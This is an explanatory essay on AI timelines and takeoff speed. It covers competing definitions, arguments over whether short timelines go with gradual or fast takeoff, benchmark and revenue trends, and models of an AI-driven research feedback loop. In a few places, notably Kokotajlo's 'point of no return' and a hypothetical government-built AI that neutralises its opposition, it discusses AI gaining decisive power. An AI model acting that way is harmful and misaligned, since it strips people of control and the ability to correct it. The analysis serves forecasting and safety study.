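# AI timelines and takeoff speed: how they correlate and what each combination implies

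## What timelines, takeoff speed and their correlation mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, given as a date or a probability distribution over dates. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. Its speed is measured in calendar time, so a faster takeoff is a shorter one. Timelines affect how long governments, companies and researchers have to prepare, while takeoff speed affects how much they can still learn and correct once AI has become powerful. Researchers disagree about whether an early date makes a fast takeoff more or less likely, partly because they use the same words for different things.

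Both quantities depend on the choice of milestones. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals. Superintelligence, a later milestone, is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters who study the automation of AI research often use an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which can replace all the human programmers on an AI project. Someone who expects an automated coder in 2029 and superintelligence in 2041 has a short timeline for the first and a fairly long one for the second.

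Sources also differ on where the timeline ends and takeoff begins. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, places takeoff after the arrival of transformative AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, places most of it before AGI, because he thinks there is more disagreement about the transition to human-level AI from AI that is below human level but already hugely important. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counts everything up to an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher as timeline, and only the later progress to superintelligence as takeoff. METR may therefore count as timeline some of the years that Davidson counts as takeoff.

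### Three measures of takeoff

The oldest of the three common measures of takeoff speed is based on world economic output. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a continuous acceleration was more likely than a breakthrough inside a small group. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent years, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test is therefore whether very rapid growth comes before explosive growth, and it doesn't specify when takeoff happens or how long it lasts.

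In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. He calculates from historical estimates of output that the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of roughly 2 to 3, and that every ratio since 1913 was below 2.

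A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can still be startling to live through. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced about 1% as much as humans did, so the total was about equal to human output. With a little growth in human output, the economy more than doubles over those four years, which makes the takeoff slow. Yet AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

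Davidson prefers to measure takeoff speed as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run all the copies needed to replace the humans. Cognitive tasks include parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a fault. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. A more practical weakness is that nobody can currently measure the share of tasks directly.

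The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a third measure, the time from automated coder to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. An intermediate milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes all human AI researchers obsolete. The measure therefore tracks automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI. It captures general ability only indirectly, through a conversion from research skill that the group describes as very rough.

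Durations on these measures are not interchangeable. Davidson's best guesses in 2023 were three years for his 20%-to-100% stretch and less than one year from AGI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Christiano's definitions alongside those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called takeoffs "fast" if they last minutes to days, "moderate" if they last months or years, and "slow" if they last decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but could be slow or fast on Christiano's, depending on how the economy grows.

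### Speed, suddenness and economic impact

A takeoff can be fast without being sudden. It is gradual if useful intermediate systems come well before the most capable ones, and sudden if capability jumps past that stage. CeSIA similarly distinguishes speed from continuity, which it treats as a measure of surprise. It allows all four combinations of speed and continuity, including a slow takeoff interrupted by an unexpected breakthrough.

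Forecasters often express AI progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The capability gap is the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, or a little over thirteen doublings. Developers would cross the gap in about thirteen years if the effective compute of the largest training run doubled every year, and in about thirteen months if it doubled every month, without a jump in either case. A sudden takeoff would require something else. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical single key insight that carries AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. The distinction between fast and sudden takeoff fades if the whole crossing takes two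 weeks, because nobody has time to use the intermediate systems.

AI capabilities and their economic impact can also advance at different speeds. Davidson distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", and thinks a fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades, so output would change slowly despite rapid technical progress. Output could also change quickly despite slower technical progress if organisations adopt more advanced systems with shorter delays than earlier ones. Physical bottlenecks can limit the impact too. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machinery and technology are held fixed. He reports GDP figures but relies mainly on capability, partly because dangerous abilities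 may appear long before economic signs do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, rejects GDP as a measure of both timelines and takeoff. He focuses instead on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects this loss to be gradual rather than to happen on a single day. He argues that faster growth lags behind the capabilities that cause it. The abilities that would let an AI, or the humans who control it, win a political or military contest may also differ from those that speed up the whole economy, and may come first. An AI might cost far too much to replace ordinary workers but still be affordable as an adviser to a political faction. Rival states might also keep their best systems off the market.

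Kokotajlo describes two hypothetical cases that Christiano's test misclassifies. In the first, new technology takes years to spread. Weaker systems have already alarmed the public, small failures have provided lessons, and many projects are competing, so the takeoff is slow in the respects that matter to Kokotajlo. But annual output growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast. In the second, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the test classifies the takeoff as slow.

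Kokotajlo also appeals to history, noting that European powers had conquered or come to dominate much of the world by 1700, well before world output visibly accelerated. This is the weaker part of his case, because an observer of the leading countries could have noticed something unusual happening. The United Kingdom's population, for example, grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, against 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that such figures made the example weaker support for his view. His conceptual argument does not depend on it. If two effects of AI depend on different abilities and different lags, the timing of one is poor evidence for the timing of the other. He proposes judging takeoff instead by whether there are warning shots, varied AI systems, widespread awareness of risk, many competing projects and a world already in upheaval. These criteria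 are closer to what people worry about but much harder to score.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Another drawback of Christiano's terms is that a "slow" takeoff, meaning a gradual one, may reach a given level of AI earlier, because useful intermediate systems help with later research. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with two curves of AI capability over time. When the curves are overlaid, the "slow" one is higher at every point.

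In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon recalls long assuming that "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, and expects policymakers to make the same mistake and conclude that they have years to spare. Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. The post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* proposes "gradual" and "sudden". One reader defended the old terms, replying to Raemon that "fast" naturally describes the slope of a curve, regardless of when the curve rises. It is safest to use "fast" and "slow" for the calendar time between two named endpoints, and "gradual" and "sudden" for whether useful intermediate systems come first.

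### Three questions about correlation

People who ask whether timelines and takeoff speed correlate may be asking any of three things.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* argues that if AGI difficulty, the total progress needed to build AGI, is held fixed, a more gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner. Davidson agrees that with fixed training requirements a faster takeoff means a later AGI, since earlier systems do less to accelerate the work. The claim is still consistent with two people disagreeing about difficulty, where one expects a gradual takeoff in the distant future because every improvement is hard, and the other expects a sudden takeoff soon because explosive growth needs only modest capability.

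One commenter on the post asked whether what stays fixed is total research effort, human research effort or the rules by which people allocate resources. Another showed that fixed difficulty alone doesn't determine which world reaches AGI first. If AGI would arrive in the same year in both worlds without help from intermediate systems, that help brings it forward in the gradual world. But if the half-way system would arrive in the same year in both, the sudden world can reach AGI first, because it covers the second half of the distance so quickly.

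Early AGI may still tend to go with fast takeoff across everything forecasters are unsure of, including how difficult AGI is. Davidson holds that at a fixed difficulty, a faster takeoff means a later AGI. He also holds that if AGI turns out to be easy, the capability gap will probably be small and developers will cross it quickly, so AGI will come early and takeoff will be fast. The two claims are consistent because only the first holds difficulty fixed. AI Futures Project finds the same association between early AGI and fast takeoff in its simulations, though Kokotajlo doubts it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.

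The choice of measure can produce some of this association by arithmetic alone. Let S be the date takeoff starts and L its length, so that it ends at S + L. Even if S and L are independent, the end date correlates with the length, because Cov(S + L, L) = Var(L), which is positive. Davidson plots the length of takeoff against its end date. AI Futures Project relates speed to the date of a coding milestone near the start, so the association it finds does not have this source. Christiano's test has a different bias. Anyone who expects the first one-year doubling of output to begin in 2030 can call the takeoff slow only if output doubles in the four years before that. If output grew by 3% in the first of those years, growth would have to average about 25% in the other three. Very short timelines therefore make a "fast" classification more likely, almost regardless of what AI itself is like.

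If a government or a group of companies changes when advanced AI arrives, for example through a pause, whether takeoff speed also changes depends on what builds up in the meantime, including any overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips, money or undiscovered efficiency gains, that developers could draw on quickly.

These questions can have answers of opposite sign, as the example of a host waiting for a guest to arrive by car shows. The arrival stands for AGI, and the final fifth of the route stands for takeoff. Suppose the host knows that the route is 100 km long. A guest who drives at a steady 80 km/h arrives after 75 minutes and spends 15 of them on the final fifth. A guest who drives the first 80 km at 40 km/h and the rest at 120 km/h arrives after 130 minutes and spends 10 of them on the final fifth. With the distance fixed, the guest who arrives earlier drives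 the final fifth more slowly.

Now suppose the host does not know where the guest is coming from. At a steady 80 km/h, a 40 km trip takes 30 minutes, with 6 for the final fifth, and a 200 km trip takes 150 minutes, with 30 for the final fifth. Early arrivals now go with quick finishes. The host might also phone and ask the guest to leave two hours later. That delay would make the final fifth quicker if it helped the guest avoid rush hour, but slower if it put the guest in the middle of it. The link between early arrivals and quick finishes can't predict the effect of the delay, because it came from differences in distance, which the phone call doesn't change.

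### The four combinations

Timelines can be short or long and takeoffs can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. In the invented dates below, the timeline is the time until the automated coder, and takeoff is the time from then until superintelligence.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Automated coder in 2028, superintelligence in 2038 | Automated coder in 2028, superintelligence in 2029 |
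| **Long timeline** | Automated coder in 2045, superintelligence in 2055 | Automated coder in 2045, superintelligence in 2046 |

The choice of milestone affects which cell a future falls in as much as it affects the dates. If timelines are measured to superintelligence instead, with 2035 as the cutoff between short and long, the future with an automated coder in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038 moves from the short row to the long one.

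## Why short timelines might come with gradual takeoff

AI systems that fall short of AGI can still speed its arrival by earning money for their developers and helping with research. If people use such systems for years before AGI, takeoff is gradual, and AGI arrives earlier than it would have without them. Christiano made this point in his 2018 essay, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made it at a conference in London. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* credits both and sets out the reasoning in full.

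### The argument at fixed difficulty

The argument first assumes that useful systems come before AGI. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out, so somebody will build it first. He thinks a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world.

It also assumes that using these systems speeds up AI research. Valuable products can attract investment, which pays for chips and researchers. AI systems can do some of the research. They can also replace workers in other industries, some of whom then move into AI as engineers, overseers or producers of training data. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* add that AI can speed up hardware development and so make computing power cheaper. The better systems that result are more useful, which speeds up research further. Raemon weakly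 expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner than a sharp one because of this feedback.

Finally, the argument assumes that AGI is equally difficult whether or not useful systems precede it. Suppose AGI takes 100 units of progress and researchers make 5 units a year. Without useful earlier systems, they need 20 years. If systems at the halfway mark are useful enough to raise the rate by half, to 7.5 units a year, the first 50 units still take 10 years, but the second 50 take about 6.7, and AGI arrives after about 16.7 years. The earlier systems shorten the timeline and also make takeoff more gradual, because people have useful AI for 6.7 years before AGI instead of having none until AGI arrives.

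More generally, let D be the total progress needed and r(p) the yearly rate of progress after p units. The time to AGI is

T = ∫₀ᴰ dp / r(p).

Raising the rate at any stage makes T smaller, and a lasting increase saves more time if it comes earlier. If useful systems appeared after 20 units instead of 50, AGI would take about 14.7 years. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* makes the same point with a graph of research speed over time. The area under the curve is total progress, and AGI requires the same total in both worlds, so it arrives later in the world with the lower curve.

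### Objections and what survives them

One reader of the post pointed out that AGI would come no sooner if investment were already saturated, meaning that developers couldn't use any more resources. In the example, the rate would stay at 5 units a year and both worlds would need 20 years. This weakens the conclusion from "earlier" to "no later". Saturation would also have to apply to AI's own contribution to research, since a company that couldn't usefully hire another engineer might still benefit from a system that designs better experiments. Useful systems would delay AGI only if they slowed research overall, perhaps by drawing engineers into product work or by alarming governments into restricting development.

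The reader who reversed the result, by fixing the date of the halfway system instead, gave a numerical example. Suppose that system would arrive in year 10 in both worlds. In the sudden world, AGI follows at once. In the gradual world, it would follow in year 15 without help from earlier systems. The reader supposed that this help brings the halfway system forward to year 5 and AGI to year 12.5, which is still later than in the sudden world. These figures are inconsistent, because the help should shorten the second half but instead lengthens it from 5 years to 7.5. A smaller speed-up fixes the inconsistency. If the halfway system arrives in year 9 and AGI in year 13, AGI still comes three years later than in the sudden world.

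The example holds difficulty fixed only if "difficulty" means the level of capability that developers have to reach. That level is the same in both worlds, and AGI can arrive first in the sudden one. But the original argument needs "difficulty" to mean the amount of work developers have to do. By that measure, AGI is easier in the sudden world, because the second half of the route takes almost no work there and years of work in the gradual world.

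Stefan Schubert, another commenter, asked what would follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. A gradual takeoff needs time, so takeoff would have to be sudden, and the sudden takeoff seems to have the shorter timeline. The reply was that the two cases differ in difficulty, because people already know enough to build AGI if it can arrive tomorrow, but they don't in the gradual case. A further commenter thought Schubert's case was a counterexample only if an impossible gradual takeoff counts as a late one. The same problem arises at the other extreme, where every improvement is hard. According to the post, a sudden takeoff then can't happen, and a gradual one comes sooner only in the sense that it can happen at all.

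Schubert's case still matters for forecasting because nobody knows how difficult AGI is. Suppose useful systems always appear after 50 units of progress, while AGI might need either 40 units or 100. At 5 units a year, the easier AGI arrives after 8 years with no useful predecessors. The harder one follows a gradual takeoff and arrives after 16.7 years instead of 20, because useful systems speed up progress. Someone who knew only that AGI had arrived in year 8 should still conclude that takeoff was sudden. The fixed-difficulty argument alone therefore can't establish the claim in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that short timelines favour a slow takeoff.

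A conditional version of the claim still holds. If the work needed to reach AGI is the same and useful systems never slow research, having them earlier cannot delay AGI, and it brings AGI forward if they speed up research at all. One commenter restated this as faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines, and called it obviously true. Another thought the original claim sounded deeper than it was because it shifted between a trivial reading and a more doubtful one. That criticism is fair, although even the trivial reading corrects the mistake that Raemon described. The substantive claims are that useful systems arrive before AGI and that using them speeds up research.

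Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, disputes the first of those claims. In a debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that an earlier system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. Christiano argues that because developers are deliberately making AI useful, its usefulness should grow more steadily than it would as a side effect. Yudkowsky's examples show that a jump is possible, but not how likely one is for AI.

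He also rejects Christiano's statement that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He thinks people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect a large impact at a later date than other forecasters do. They expect it earlier only relative to superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. This fairly describes how forecasters differ, and it is compatible with the fixed-difficulty argument, because forecasters who disagree about takeoff often disagree about difficulty too.

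### Whether progress has been continuous

By late 2026, there was direct evidence that systems short of AGI were useful enough to bring in a great deal of money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. More revenue means more money for computing power, which the argument depends on.

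The acceleration comes partly from adding the companies' revenues together. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue also doesn't measure how much additional research the money buys.

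Technical progress has been fairly continuous too. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year.

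Epoch AI lists thirteen successive record-holders among reasoning models, from o1-mini at 136.6 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points, and no later record exceeded the one before it by more than 3.2, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate. But o1-mini itself had scored 6.6 points above the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

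*Epoch AI's AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis, places the change in April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster. Such an acceleration doesn't by itself make a takeoff sudden. However, the scores are imprecise, and the 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) is wider than any of the later steps between records. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness.

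METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. *METR's Time Horizon 1.1 (2026)* reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With METR's previous set of tasks the figure was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, while raising GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The slope of the trend therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models. *Metavert's METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood on October 6, 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

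| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled in about two months while the 80% horizon barely moved. The confidence intervals are too wide to confirm either a jump or very little progress. Newer models are even harder to judge because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at 16 hours or more.

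A newer result is a reason not to rely on smooth trends. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on problems it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons of this kind could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimated Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of that forecast. Astra came close to the top of the test, so this estimate is rough. The test also measures a narrower ability than usefulness at work, where models can normally reason at length.

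The trend may continue for a while. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic dated November 5, 2026, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR also saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The assessment covers only one company, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times while preparing it.

None of these measurements settles the dispute with Yudkowsky. He accepts that some quantity will always have changed continuously before a breakthrough, but argues that the breakthrough's effects can still be abrupt. The strongest evidence against him so far is that people pay large sums for systems well short of AGI. But benchmark scores from before AI takes over most AI research can't show whether progress will stay on trend afterwards.

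### The missing growth in world output

World output has not accelerated the way Christiano's test for a slow takeoff would require. Christiano also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. If the first two-year doubling begins in 2032, the latest eight-year doubling that could come before it runs from the start of 2024 to the end of 2031. If output grows by about 3% a year from 2024 through 2026, it must then grow by about 13% a year for the next five years to complete that doubling.

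Today's ordinary growth is therefore evidence that AGI is not close if one is confident in Christiano's account, and evidence for a fast takeoff in his sense if one is confident that AGI is close. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Ordinary economic growth is weaker evidence against gradual progress in capability. One commenter on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* suggested that rapid progress might delay the economic signs of that progress. A developer that expects a much better model within months has little reason to build products around the current one. The revenue figures show that developers are selling their current models anyway, but revenue can grow severalfold from a small base without raising world output much.

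The post also proposes applying Christiano's test to AI capability instead of output, but the result then depends on the scale used to measure capability. METR's 50% horizon doubles almost three times a year. Epoch AI's index has risen from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, so it has not doubled. A ratio of doubling times is weak evidence about takeoff unless the scale measures something people care about, such as the value of the work AI can do.

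### AGI soon, physical change later

Someone can also combine a short timeline with a slow takeoff by expecting AGI soon but a long delay before it transforms the physical world. Ajeya Cotra describes this position in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (*Planned Obsolescence*). She suspects that many people who worry little about existential risk from AI hold this view, and that disagreement about the danger is still mostly disagreement about timelines.

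Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by mid-2028, then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, the fields would make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little meanwhile, but that AI then makes centuries' worth of advances within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on, so the acceleration is more gradual and people see physical signs of it before science is fully automated. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

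The sceptics Cotra describes think automated research might make technical progress only modestly faster, or might just keep it from slowing down. Economies at the technological frontier could then sustain growth of about 2% a year for longer, or add perhaps half a percentage point to it. On this view, AGI could arrive in 2028 and a takeoff in Cotra's sense might never follow.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a less capable kind of AI, which makes the time from AGI to superintelligence look longer. If their "AGI" cannot do all the intellectual work of science, a modest effect on technology is unsurprising. If it can, a modest effect is much harder to argue for, because experiments, construction and regulation would have to hold back progress even with a vast supply of expert labour. Such limits are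 plausible for years but much less so for many decades, because the same AI could work on removing them.

This position is independent of the fixed-difficulty argument, which is about useful systems before AGI. AGI could arrive suddenly and still take decades to change the physical world, or arrive after years of useful systems and change it within months. Cotra also expects the opposite correlation. She thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date for fully automated science, though with more room for acceleration before then. She is comparing worlds in which AI progress is generally easier or harder, not holding difficulty fixed.

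## Why short timelines might come with fast takeoff

Automating AI research could cause both early AGI and fast takeoff. If a system well short of AGI can do most of the work of improving AI, developers may build it fairly soon and then need only months for progress that would otherwise take years. Useful early systems also bring AGI forward in the argument for gradual takeoff, but there they assist human researchers over a long period instead of replacing them.

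### The research feedback loop

The loop starts when AI writes and debugs code for researchers, which lets them test more ideas. Some of those ideas make AI more capable or cheaper to run, and the improved systems write the code for the next round. Later systems can also choose experiments and interpret the results. Once AI can do every part of the research, a developer can add researchers by running more copies, and each software improvement makes the copies better or lets the developer run more of them.

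Suppose a project spends half its time on coding, a quarter on choosing and interpreting experiments, and a quarter waiting for experiments to run. If AI made coding instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. If AI also chose and interpreted experiments instantly, the project would go four times as fast. After that, it could speed up further only if the experiments took less time, which better algorithms might achieve.

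*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways that better technology feeds back into research. Greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in the model are complements, so plenty of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. For example, a developer with a million extra programmers would still have to wait for people to decide what to build.

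*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, lists this software loop as one of three feedback loops that could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI's own work. Each cycle of the software loop could be quick because a developer can run a new algorithm on chips it already has.

### Why an early start might mean a fast takeoff

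The loop starts sooner if AI can automate AI research at a lower level of capability. Suppose developers make 5 units of progress a year, and 50 a year once AI has automated AI research. AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks after 50 units and all of them after 100. The table compares a world where AI automates research after 40 units with one where it does so after 80.

| Progress needed to automate AI research | Research automated | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Time from a fifth of tasks to all |
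|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | Year 8 | Year 9.2 | 1 year |
| 80 units | Year 16 | Year 16.4 | 6.4 years |

In the first scenario, AGI arrives early and takeoff lasts a year. Research speeds up before AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, so most companies have had little reason to reorganise around AI by then. In the second scenario, companies have six years to adapt.

The association reverses if takeoff is measured from when AI automates research. Going from that point to AGI takes 1.2 years in the early world and 0.4 years in the late one, because the late world has less progress left to make. Forecasters who measure takeoff from the arrival of an automated coder, as the AI Futures Model does, therefore need another reason to expect early takeoffs to be faster.

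AI research could be among the first kinds of skilled work that AI automates. It happens on computers, and many experiments produce a score that a system can learn from. Developers have also converged on targeting coding and AI research, as Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He disputes the usual inference that superintelligence in every domain would follow soon after.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) formalises this doubt by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become superhuman at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to check or data is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely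 in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term, although an advanced narrow system might discover methods that improve broad capabilities too.

The argument for early, fast takeoff has a real weakness. The easier it is to automate AI research with narrow skills, the sooner AI can start speeding up its own development, but the less we can infer from that about how close AI is to doing everything else.

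### How quickly improvements would follow one another

A simple equation shows when the loop speeds up and when it slows down:

g = A·R^λ·S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power, and g is its yearly growth rate. R is research effort and A is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

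If research effort (R) stays fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency (S) falls as software improves. Full automation changes this, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If β is 0.75 instead, the factor is 2^(0.15), or about 1.11, and progress slows. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by about a thousand, take 7.5 times as long as the first doubling in the accelerating case and 16.7 times as long in the slowing one.

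Takeoff can be fast even in the slowing case. A commonly used estimate is that software efficiency triples every year, or doubles every seven and a half months. At that pace, ten doublings take a little over six years. If full automation makes the first doubling ten times faster, the ten doublings take about six months in the accelerating case and just over a year in the slowing one. Over this range, the initial jump in research speed matters as much as whether progress keeps accelerating.

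The formula can't hold forever, because in the accelerating case it gives infinite efficiency after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling. In practice, β would rise as software approached its physical limits, so forecasting how much the loop would improve AI also requires estimating those limits.

### Returns to software research

The loop accelerates if λ/β is above 1. If software efficiency has grown steadily while research effort has also grown, researchers can estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works because the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

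Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling per year for both efficiency and effort, which makes the ratio exactly 1. Among the other estimates of efficiency growth they collect, a tenfold yearly gain across all stages of training would raise the ratio to about 2.1 if effort still tripled. Estimates for pretraining, the stage where a model learns from a large body of text, are as low as 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale, which would give ratios of 0.8 and 0.4. The evidence therefore allows anything from a loop that fades quickly to one that accelerates strongly.

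*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from historical evidence that the feedback loop created by automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models how large the resulting explosion would be. The model needs values for the returns to research, the initial speed-up, the diminishing returns to parallel work and the distance to the limits of software.

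They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, according to the summary by their research organisation, Forethought. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with computing power and software both contributing. They give only about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in less than one.

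The agreement between *How Quick and Big* and its predecessor is weaker support than it looks, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. How far software efficiency can improve is even less certain. Davidson interviewed people about how far it could go beyond the level of the human brain, and he calls the results especially speculative. In a discussion of *How Quick and Big*, he agreed that a much wider range of limits would be fair, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. This uncertainty makes the 20% figure hard to rely on.

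### Whether experiments hold the loop back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests require many chips. If automation adds a vast number of researchers but no chips, the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can substitute for experiments. The extra researchers might design better tests or learn enough from small ones, but they might also just add to the number of experiments waiting for chips.

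Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight in research, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort grows about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, and adding more labour would never make it double.

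Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ > β, as in the equation above. When σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that response gives an estimate of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

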